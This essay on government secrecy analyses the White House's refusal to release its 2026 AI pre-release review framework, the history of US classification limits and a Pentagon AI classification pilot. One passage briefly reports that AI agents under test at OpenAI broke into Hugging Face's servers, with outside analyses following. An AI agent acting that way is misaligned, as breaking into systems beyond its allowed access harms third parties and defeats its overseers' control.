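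The fullest description of the refusal is in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes. It summarises the office's letter and the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The office, answering for all four agencies, found 30 records totalling 60 pages. It withheld every page and said it could not reasonably separate out anything for release.

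| Records | Exemptions claimed | What the claim supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July, 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another law), 5 (privileged) | The government now regards at least part of the text as a national security secret | Who classified it, when, and how much of it |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May, 7 pages | 5 | Officials and lawyers discussed legal authority before Trump signed the order | Whether any final legal justification exists |
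| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September, 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) | The names came from companies' customer lists | How officials chose among the customers |

According to the index, officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. They sent a message about partners roughly once every three days that summer. The names came from customer lists, so organisations seem to have usually got early access by being customers of a leading AI company. Those without such a contract, such as small water utilities, may have had little chance of getting it.

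The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Perhaps no such document exists, or another agency holds it, or the search missed it.

### How much the exemptions prove

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated that the information must meet the substantive tests in Obama's executive order on classification and that an official must have followed the order's procedures. An agency can't use the exemption to withhold a document just by saying it is sensitive.

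The refusal letter doesn't show which classification level an official chose, or whether anyone chose one. It says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase, which may be careless drafting, falls somewhere between the standards for Secret ("serious" damage) and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage) in Obama's order.

It is also hard to reconcile with the remark on 3 August that "things are unclassified". The official may have been speaking loosely or may not have known the framework's status, or someone may have classified it later. Obama's order allows officials to classify a document after a member of the public has asked for it, but only if they consider each document individually and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part or directs the work. A court would give little weight to an anonymous remark to reporters.

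The emails to AI companies raise a similar puzzle. If each message contained classified information, the recipients needed clearances and a secure system to read it on. This is possible, since some employees of large AI companies hold clearances. The government may instead be arguing that a single name is harmless, but that an adversary could use the full list to learn which organisations had been able to repair their systems and which had not. This is the mosaic theory, and it has some force here because a list of everyone with early access would also be a list of targets for anyone who wanted to steal the model.

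The claim under Exemption 3 rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A company's description of a flaw in its software would fit easily, but a framework that officials wrote themselves fits much less well, unless it repeats something a company told them. In many national security cases, Exemptions 1 and 3 protect the same thing. In the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), for example, both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. In the framework case, a judge could accept one exemption and reject the other.

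Exemption 5 protects internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice to their clients. The draft order is a strong candidate for withholding because it predates the decision and includes legal discussion. The framework is a weaker candidate because the White House had called it complete. The privilege for presidential communications can cover an entire finished document, which might explain why the office released nothing. But the government had already gone through the framework with Meta, Nvidia and others. Courts allow the exemption to cover documents shared with outside advisers, but are much less willing to do so when the outsiders have their own interests at stake.

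Lawyers have good reason to claim several exemptions at once, because the government can keep a record secret if any one of them holds. Suppose, with invented odds, that the government has a 50 per cent chance of withholding the framework under Exemption 1, 30 per cent under Exemption 3 and 40 per cent under Exemption 5. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21 per cent, so the government has a 79 per cent chance of winning. A lawyer would therefore include Exemption 3 even if they thought it would probably fail. The claims show which arguments the government thought it could make in October, but are weak evidence of why officials chose secrecy in August.

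As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

### Why officials might have kept it secret

The framework's secrecy could have spread from the classified benchmarks. A document about which models are tested may well mention the test, and anyone who restated a classified threshold would have had to carry the marking over. The Exemption 1 claim fits this explanation. But derivative classification should affect only the paragraphs that restate classified information. If the framework has 40 paragraphs and three describe the threshold, officials could remove those and release the other 37. Some of the text probably repeats what Trump's order had already made public. The leaked definition of a covered model was also vague, which suggests that the document doesn't state the threshold.

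There is more direct evidence that officials wanted to protect their internal deliberations, at least for the draft order. People drafting a policy need to be able to raise bad ideas and hear from lawyers that they are bad. The Moynihan Commission accepted this too. But the need mostly ends when the policy is finished, and it doesn't justify withholding a text that officials have shown to the companies it applies to. Withholding the draft also leaves Congress and the public without any statement of the legal authority for the review, because the draft was the only record the government identified on that subject.

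Protecting confidential business information is a convincing reason to withhold the names of trusted partners. A rival could use a list of Anthropic's or OpenAI's best customers to win them away, and a company that expected officials to publish its list might refuse to share it. But officials could have released any written criteria for choosing partners without naming them. This reason is weaker for withholding the framework itself, because the government did not claim Exemption 4 for it.

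The remaining possibility is that the White House preferred to keep its options open. Outsiders who can't read the rules can't show that officials applied them to one company and not to another. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration had already used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and had retaliated against AI companies. Allen's employer is suing the administration, and nothing public shows that officials have used the framework in this way.

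The timing favours this explanation. In August an official defended withholding the framework as a matter of choice and gave no security reason. The national security claim appeared in October, after a lawsuit forced the government to give legal grounds. A plan to hold a public event about the framework also suggests that officials wanted credit for it without showing it to anyone. But people often have reasons they don't give to reporters, and an official worried about an adversary might have thought it unwise to say so.

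The same administration has withheld documents unrelated to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reported that the Justice Department, in a letter of 6 November, refused to release a memo by the former attorney general Pam Bondi on the legality of accepting a jet from Qatar. A White House official called this "standard procedure" for cabinet members' advice to the president. The refusal makes it more likely that the framework would have stayed secret even without classified tests. But the government had a better argument for withholding the memo, because it was confidential advice to one person, while the framework sets out a procedure for companies to follow.

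These explanations can all be partly true, because different people may have had different reasons and the records differ. A preference for discretion probably explains the August decision best, and the protection of customer lists probably explains much of the secrecy about partners. The evidence that classification spread to the framework is weaker, because the government made that claim late and hasn't shown what it covers. A preference for discretion is the easiest motive to allege and the hardest to disprove, so it should not be accepted merely because the other explanations are incomplete.

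The date the framework was classified could settle much of this. If an official marked it Secret on 31 July, before anyone had asked for it, secrecy about the benchmarks probably did spread, and the official who spoke to reporters was mistaken. If the marking dates from after 7 August, the decision not to publish came first, and the government then used classification to defend it. The court could ask for a sworn statement of the date, which the government could probably provide safely, since it would not reveal any of the framework's contents.

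### Private models and a government project

This secrecy began with cyber tests of privately owned models rather than with weights in a government project, and that difference affects what we can predict from the episode.

Officials who wanted to keep the benchmarks secret had at least a plausible reason to worry about publishing the framework, because the rules for a test are closely tied to the test itself. A decision about whether to release a model is much less closely tied to the model's weights, so the framework case doesn't show that officials who keep weights secret would also keep release decisions secret.

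Private companies can still tell the public about their own models. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the break-in, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis, as Protect Democracy pointed out in its complaint. The public learned a good deal about a dangerous failure while the government's review rules were still secret. But a company whose cleared staff received the NSA's classified results could not publish them.

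In a government project, the people deciding what to publish would also own the model and run the tests. With no customer lists to protect, they would lose the best reason for hiding the trusted partners' names. But they could directly classify the project's incident reports and risk assessments, which they cannot do with a report that OpenAI writes about its own model.

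## Whether limits on secrecy have held

A project that keeps its weights secret but publishes its decisions about risk needs a limit on secrecy that lasts for years, through changes of president and embarrassing results. American governments have set limits on their own secrecy since the 1970s. Some of these limits have lasted, though often not in their intended form.

### Limits in the president's own order

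The ban on classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment dates from Nixon's 1972 order. Carter extended it in 1978 to cover hiding violations of the law, and every later president has kept the ban.

The rule about doubt has been less stable. Presidents reversed it four times between 1978 and 2009, and none of them needed a vote in Congress. In 1978 Carter told officials not to classify information if they reasonably doubted the need. In 1982 Reagan told them to protect doubtful information as if it were classified until someone with authority decided. Clinton restored a rule against classifying in cases of significant doubt in 1995, George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and Obama put it back in 2009.

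The ban on concealment may have survived because it constrains officials so little. It applies only if someone classifies information "in order to" hide misconduct, and an official with an embarrassing memorandum can nearly always point to some possible damage as well. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York let the government withhold CIA records about waterboarding, rejecting the argument that an illegal interrogation technique could not be a protected intelligence method.

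Obama's order provides several ways to contest a classification, all decided within the executive branch. Someone with a clearance can challenge it first at the agency and then before the appeals panel, and the order forbids retaliation for doing so. The panel also hears appeals from the public. ISOO's director can order an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the president.

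In 2011 William Leonard, who had run ISOO until 2008, asked the office to penalise the people responsible for marking an email Secret. The government had prosecuted Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, for keeping documents that included the email. Leonard thought nothing in it deserved classification, and the NSA had declassified it after the indictment. ISOO declined to find a violation. Ordinary employees have little reason to seek penalties when a former head of the oversight office could not get one over an email that was already public.

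The appeals panel has been much more willing to overrule agencies, as its reversal rate shows, but even its power has depended on who was president. In 2003 Bush gave the head of the CIA a veto over the panel's decisions about intelligence sources and methods, and Obama later removed the veto.

The order's expiry dates have only partly worked. Officials have released huge numbers of old records since 1995, but agencies still review records before releasing them at 25 years. Experienced officials read each page before deciding. AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, which reports a speech by the former Air Force security director Winston Beauchamp, even describes the review as a legal requirement, and later laws on nuclear secrets do require some of it.

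### The Public Interest Declassification Board

The Government Secrecy Act, which Moynihan and Helms introduced in 1997, would have put limits on secrecy into law, so that a president could not remove them alone. A Senate committee approved a revised version in 1998, but the Clinton White House objected to parts of it and the Senate never voted on it. In late 2000, Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) instead. The president appoints five of its nine members, and congressional leaders appoint the other four. The board can only recommend that officials release information or change the rules.

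Its first major report came out in 2008, and Obama's order adopted many of the recommendations, including a National Declassification Center to coordinate agencies' work. The Moynihan Commission had asked for such a center 12 years before the order.

Obama then asked the Public Interest Declassification Board to design a more fundamental reform. Its report, *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012), concluded that the government "keeps too many secrets, and keeps them too long". It found that officials mostly classified by rote and had every incentive to avoid risk, and that their estimates of the damage from disclosure were often speculation. Classification guides had not kept up with the growth of digital records, and agencies seldom shared the guides for fear of losing control over their information.

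The board also calculated that human review had become impossible. One intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, or 20 million filing cabinets of text. One person working full time could review ten cabinets a year, so the board estimated that the agency would need two million reviewers. Spreading the work over the 18 months reduces this to about 1.3 million, which is still impractical.

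The best known of the report's 14 recommendations was to replace the three levels of classification with two, keeping Top Secret and creating a single lower level. Officials often couldn't tell Confidential from Secret and chose the higher one. The government also had only two standards for clearances, storage and computer networks, so a third level made little practical difference. In 2011 Confidential accounted for about 15 per cent of all classification decisions, but 61 per cent of the State Department's original decisions.

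Merging the levels would remove one kind of overclassification almost by definition, without making any pages public. The board saw this danger and wrote that much of the material then classified as Confidential should become unclassified.

It also proposed that officials ask how much protection information needed instead of how much damage its release might do. Guides would name a specific consequence of disclosure and the harm from failing to share the information. Weighing the two would be a useful change from Obama's order. But officials would still have to consider damage, since they can't judge how much protection information needs without some idea of what would happen if it got out.

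The board also recommended a "safe harbor" from punishment for officials who decided in good faith not to classify something. Another recommendation was to mark information "Short-term" if it was sensitive only until an event had passed, so that it would then become public automatically, without review. In the board's example, the Gulf War ceasefire on 28 February 1991 could have triggered the release of many operational records. An AI project could use the same marking for the date of a training run or a software flaw awaiting repair.

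The remaining proposals included systematic review of old information about nuclear stockpiles, clearer definitions of intelligence sources and methods, and more authority for the declassification centre. Agencies that refused to share their declassification guidance would lose the power to declassify. The board wanted a steering committee led by the White House to push the proposals through, because agencies had responded badly to the draft. The board's chair told Obama that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem".

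At the end of 2013 the Obama administration agreed to set up an interagency committee to consider the reforms. The government never made the main structural change, which was to cut the three classification levels to two. In 2016 the director of national intelligence asked the intelligence agencies whether they could stop using the lowest level, Confidential, but the government still has all three.

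The board's later reports focused increasingly on managing the backlog. In 2014 the board proposed that the government decide centrally which historical topics to declassify first, after the public had suggested more than 150 topics, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Recommendations and Reports*. In 2020 it proposed a uniform, modernised system, with the director of national intelligence leading the reform and agencies sharing technology, including AI. Agencies have been more willing to accept the technology than the changes to their powers.

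Aftergood, who ran FAS's project on government secrecy for many years, criticised the board for addressing the classification system's efficiency rather than its criteria. Faster classification is little improvement if officials classify the wrong things. The criticism fits the 2014 and 2020 reports well. It is a little unfair to the 2012 report, which recommended narrower definitions and a weighing of harms, but even that report didn't list subjects that officials should stop classifying.

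The Public Interest Declassification Board still exists. Five members met online in November 2026 and discussed recent requests from Congress (brogers, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*, board blog post, 2026). Members had spent much of an April meeting reviewing records connected with one such request (Public Interest Declassification Board, *PIDB Executive Session held on April 27, 2026*, 2026).

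It is also still asking for papers that the 9/11 Commission compiled more than 20 years ago, including a summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings and notes on senior officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations. The commission wanted its records released as fully as possible. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026) reported on the effort just before the 25th anniversary of the attacks. Expert members with access to secrets can evidently identify what ought to be public, but persuading an agency to release it can take decades.

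### What Congress passed

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 was much more modest than Moynihan's bill and did not change the legal standard for classification. It required regular training for people who classify information and let agencies consider how well employees classified information when awarding bonuses. It also required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' practices by 2013 and again by 2016.

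These evaluations were the closest thing to the independent audits that critics wanted. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general looked at a small sample of documents and found weaknesses in how the department ran its programme, but no sign of widespread misclassification. That may be right, but the inspectors, like ISOO's reviewers in the 1980s and 1990s, applied a permissive standard. The act also didn't require anyone to release a document that an inspector thought harmless.

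In May 2023 a group of senators from both parties introduced two bills. The stronger would have allowed classification only where the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure. It would also have charged agencies according to how many classified records they produced, and used the money for declassification. The charge was a clever idea, because the official who classifies a document currently bears almost none of the cost. In December Congress left the charge out of its annual defence bill but included milder measures, mainly on training, technology and support for the PIDB.

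The Classification Reform for Transparency Act of 2024, from Senators Gary Peters and John Cornyn, would have created a task force to narrow the criteria for classification. The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress has told agencies to train people, collect statistics and study technology, but it has repeatedly stopped short of deciding what they may classify. One reason is a constitutional dispute, since presidents claim authority over national security information as commander in chief. The Atomic Energy Act shows, however, that Congress can write a classification law that presidents accept, at least when the law requires more secrecy.

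### Making officials explain themselves

Writing for the Brennan Center in 2011, Goitein and Shapiro proposed that officials fill in a short electronic form giving their reasons whenever they classify something. Inspectors general would audit some of these decisions and identify people who repeatedly got them wrong, and agencies would have to impose consequences. Employees could earn small cash rewards for successfully challenging a colleague's marking.

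Aftergood objected that officials can always supply a rationale for secrecy. Many past cases support him, including the B-29 accident report and the Navy's drug totals. An official at an AI laboratory could write that a risk assessment "may help an adversary estimate our capabilities", which would be true of almost any informative risk assessment.

The form might do little by itself. For the invented official who classified the threshold memorandum, classifying it took $5 worth of time, while releasing it carried an expected personal penalty of $600. If the form takes another 20 minutes, worth $20, classifying costs $25. The official would then release documents when the chance of harm is below 1 in 12,000, instead of 1 in 60,000. That would free some harmless papers, but the memorandum's risk is 1 in 500, so it would stay secret.

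The form is more useful when somebody else reads it. An auditor who sees the same sentence on 300 documents can ask exactly what an adversary would learn from each one. A written reason also records the official's explanation at the time, so a lawyer can't easily replace it with a better one two years later. Such a note, if dated, would have settled one of the main disputes about the 2026 framework for reviewing AI models. Aftergood's objection is therefore strong if officials only have to write down their reasons, but weaker if an outsider can test them.

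Aftergood preferred to remove subjects from the classification guides, so that officials would no longer have an approved reason to cite. Obama's order requires agencies to review their guides at least every five years. In the first round, 25 agencies examined 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869 (28 per cent), according to Price (2012), *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*.

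Even a large cut in the number of classification guides may not reduce secrecy, because merging two guides can leave every secret in place. FAS's *DoD Reports “Impressive Strides” in Updating Classification*, written while the review was under way, noted that the Navy had newly cancelled 237 of its 820 guides, the Army 21 of 363 and the Air Force 27 of 283. The Pentagon did not identify the guides, and some were no longer in use, so outsiders couldn't tell how much information was no longer classified as a result. Each agency was also reviewing its own guides, and no outsider could insist on a change.

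### High fences around narrow areas

The Energy Department narrowed what it classified more thoroughly in the 1990s. In 1995, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the department's classification policy and recommended "high fences around narrow areas". Under this approach, the department would guard a small, precisely defined set of secrets very strictly and stop classifying related information that was less sensitive. Kokotajlo's compromise would do essentially the same with model weights.

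The department had already begun opening its files under Hazel O'Leary. In 1995 she also ordered a fundamental review of its classification policy, in which technical experts checked whether each topic in the guides still needed protection. They recommended releasing hundreds of topics. But officials also considered raising the protection for the most sensitive facts about weapon design.

At the end of 1997 the department issued new public regulations. They list the kinds of nuclear information that officials should normally presume unclassified, such as basic science and civilian reactors, and the kinds they should presume secret, such as detailed weapon designs. The rules still include the presumption that information solely about public health and safety is unclassified. The department has also published lists of the topics it has declassified since 1946, which let a historian or physicist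 point to the earlier decision when someone tries to withhold the same fact again.

Some of the openness did not last. In 1998 and 1999, amid alarm about Chinese spying on American nuclear laboratories, Congress required agencies to check old records for stray nuclear secrets before releasing them. The Public Interest Declassification Board wrote in 2012 that agencies were applying these laws with a "no risk" approach. In 2006 the National Security Archive published documents from which reviewers had removed figures for how many missiles the United States had in the 1960s and 1970s, although the defence secretary of the time had given Congress some of those figures in public.

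Defenders of the checks can argue that one overlooked page of weapon design might do more harm than thousands of harmless pages do good, and some released files had contained nuclear information by mistake. But that argument doesn't justify withholding published missile counts, which are clearly not weapon designs. The department's narrowing of secrecy held best where it had named particular topics as unclassified, and worst where frightened reviewers had to find the boundary themselves in old boxes of mixed records.

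The Pentagon tried something similar with its space programmes. It wanted to move some special access programmes down to ordinary Top Secret, according to Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024). John Plumb, then its head of space policy, said that "policy is not the only reason to hide something" in such a programme, and that there had to be technical reasons too. This was a fairly candid admission that officials had used the most restrictive form of secrecy to protect policies. Eleven months later, an Air & Space Forces Magazine headline described the Space Force as still "stymied by classification". Even if the effort had fully succeeded, it would mainly have helped cleared staff and allies.

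### NSDD-189

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which calls for federally funded fundamental research to remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the government must classify the research. It may not impose other restrictions on unclassified research unless a statute provides for them.

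Officials worried about Soviet access to American science had tried to limit what researchers could say at conferences. NSDD-189 made them choose between classifying the work, with requirements such as clearances and secure buildings, and leaving it unrestricted. They were no longer supposed to rely on vague requests to be careful with unclassified findings.

The directive has lasted unusually well for a document that any president could withdraw. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it less than two months after the attacks of September 2001, and the Defense Department told its staff to follow it in 2010. Even so, in 2004 two associations of American universities reported 138 clauses in research awards at 20 institutions that restricted publication or the participation of foreigners. The government can also still use export controls to restrict research, because those controls rest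 on statutes.

Bird flu research was a hard test of the policy. In 2011 two teams with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. It couldn't require this because the research was unclassified. After months of argument the board reversed its recommendation, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

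Someone who thinks the papers were dangerous could reasonably call this a failure of NSDD-189. The government had no good way to handle a finding that became alarming only after scientists had made it in an open laboratory. But the limit held under pressure, and the dispute took place in public.

Much of an AI project would fall outside NSDD-189, which distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work and from industrial development and production. Building a frontier model fits those last categories better. The directive would protect a university team with a federal grant to study how models deceive people, but not the same study done by the project's own staff inside a secure building.

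The directive has no outside enforcer, no expiry date and no penalties. It has lasted partly because universities know what it says and complain when an agency ignores it. Some refuse grants that restrict publication. A rule about an AI project's risk assessments would probably need similar defenders, who would lose something if officials broke it.

### The Pentagon's automated classification pilot

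On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools the Air Force developed. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the department had six months to begin a small deployment. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. Feinberg said outdated procedures had caused incorrect markings and kept data confined to separate systems.

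In 2018 the Pentagon was already looking for software that could help choose a document's classification level and remove the parts a particular reader should not see, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018). By late November 2026 the department was rolling out its new system for handling classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

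ACME could correct several faults. Beauchamp explained that people who write classification guides usually can't compare their work with other guides, because most are on paper. Some guides allow the same information to be either unclassified or Top Secret. A related tool called Battering Ram turns the guides into a database that records the conditions under which each fact belongs at each level. Software with such a database could find contradictions, mark each paragraph separately and flag expired classifications. It could also show a nervous official that a fact is unclassified, which would give them some cover for not classifying it.

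Classification software can't determine whether a guide protects the wrong things. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force asked for a system to manage Obama's order, ISOO's rules and the department's existing policy and guidance. If a guide contains a bad rule, following it more consistently makes overclassification worse. Suppose a guide for a military AI programme lists all test results as Secret, and staff write 1,000 harmless documents that each mention a test result. Working from memory, they overlook the rule in 200 cases and overclassify the other 800 documents. Software that missed the rule in only ten cases would overclassify 990.

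The same database would also make the mistake easier to fix. If someone with authority removed the line about test results, the software could find and correct all 990 documents, while people working with paper files might take years. So ACME's effect depends largely on who is allowed to change the guides and whether anyone outside the programme can request changes. The department's own under secretary for intelligence and security will be in charge of the trial, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

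Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification. But he warned that it could also make mistakes faster and give an adversary more information to piece together. Tools trained on past markings could also reproduce the caution of the people who did the marking. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

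The Air Force wants the pilot to get data to military users more quickly, and the memo lists slow innovation and poor sharing between systems as problems. The memo also mentions the public's trust, but nothing in its reported terms requires the department to publish a document that ACME finds unclassified. Officials could still mark the document as controlled information or withhold it.

### Where limits have lasted

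A law Congress passed in 1992 on records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy combined more safeguards than any of these cases. It presumed that the records should be public and listed the grounds for delaying release. An independent board could order agencies to disclose records, and only the president could overrule it. The law also required the release of every record by October 2017 unless the president certified that releasing it would still do harm.

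The board, which worked from 1994 to 1998, opened most of the records over the agencies' objections. The deadline was less effective, because Presidents Trump and Biden allowed further delays. The PIDB wrote to the White House about the remaining records in 2021 and 2023, and Trump ordered them released in 2025. But the delays were public, and each president had to justify withholding a shrinking number of documents.

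| Limit | Did the public know which subjects were secret or open? | Could someone outside the agency order release? | Did secrecy have an end date? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hiding embarrassment, 1972 | No, it concerned motives | Rarely in practice | No | The wording lasted, but officials seldom enforced it |
| Release after 25 years, 1995 | Partly, through listed exemptions | Yes, the appeals panel | Yes | Many releases, then a large backlog |
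| NSDD-189, 1985 | Yes, by definition | No | Not applicable | Mostly held, with exceptions in contracts |
| Energy Department's narrowing, 1995–97 | Yes, in regulations and lists | No | No | Held for named topics but not for many old files |
| Kennedy records law, 1992 | Yes, in the statute | Yes, an independent board | Yes | Nearly everything released, some of it late |

All three of the more successful cases have public definitions, which let outsiders notice a breach in a way that rules about an official's motives do not. Outside reviewers seem to help most when they can order release and have a steady supply of cases. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) has the expertise but can't order release, while the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has that power but has hardly used it. End dates work poorly if officials can insist on reading everything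 before it is released, but they do force someone to ask for more time.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. The five limits covered different subjects and began in different political circumstances, so the safeguards may not explain the results. Congress passed the Kennedy law after a popular film revived suspicions of a conspiracy, and public pressure might have opened many of the files even without an independent board. Governments may also accept strong safeguards mainly where they have little left to hide. The Kennedy records were about 30 years old when Congress acted, and the scientists covered by NSDD-189 were already used to publishing.

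None of these limits required officials to publish a current decision about a dangerous technology that a rival was trying to steal. The nearest example is the presumption about public health and safety at the Energy Department, which also holds some of the most closely guarded information in the country. A useful test would be to count how many of the department's safety findings since 1997, including the embarrassing ones, it published within a year. If it published most of them that quickly, that would be much better evidence for a similar rule in an AI project than the fact that the presumption is still in the regulation.
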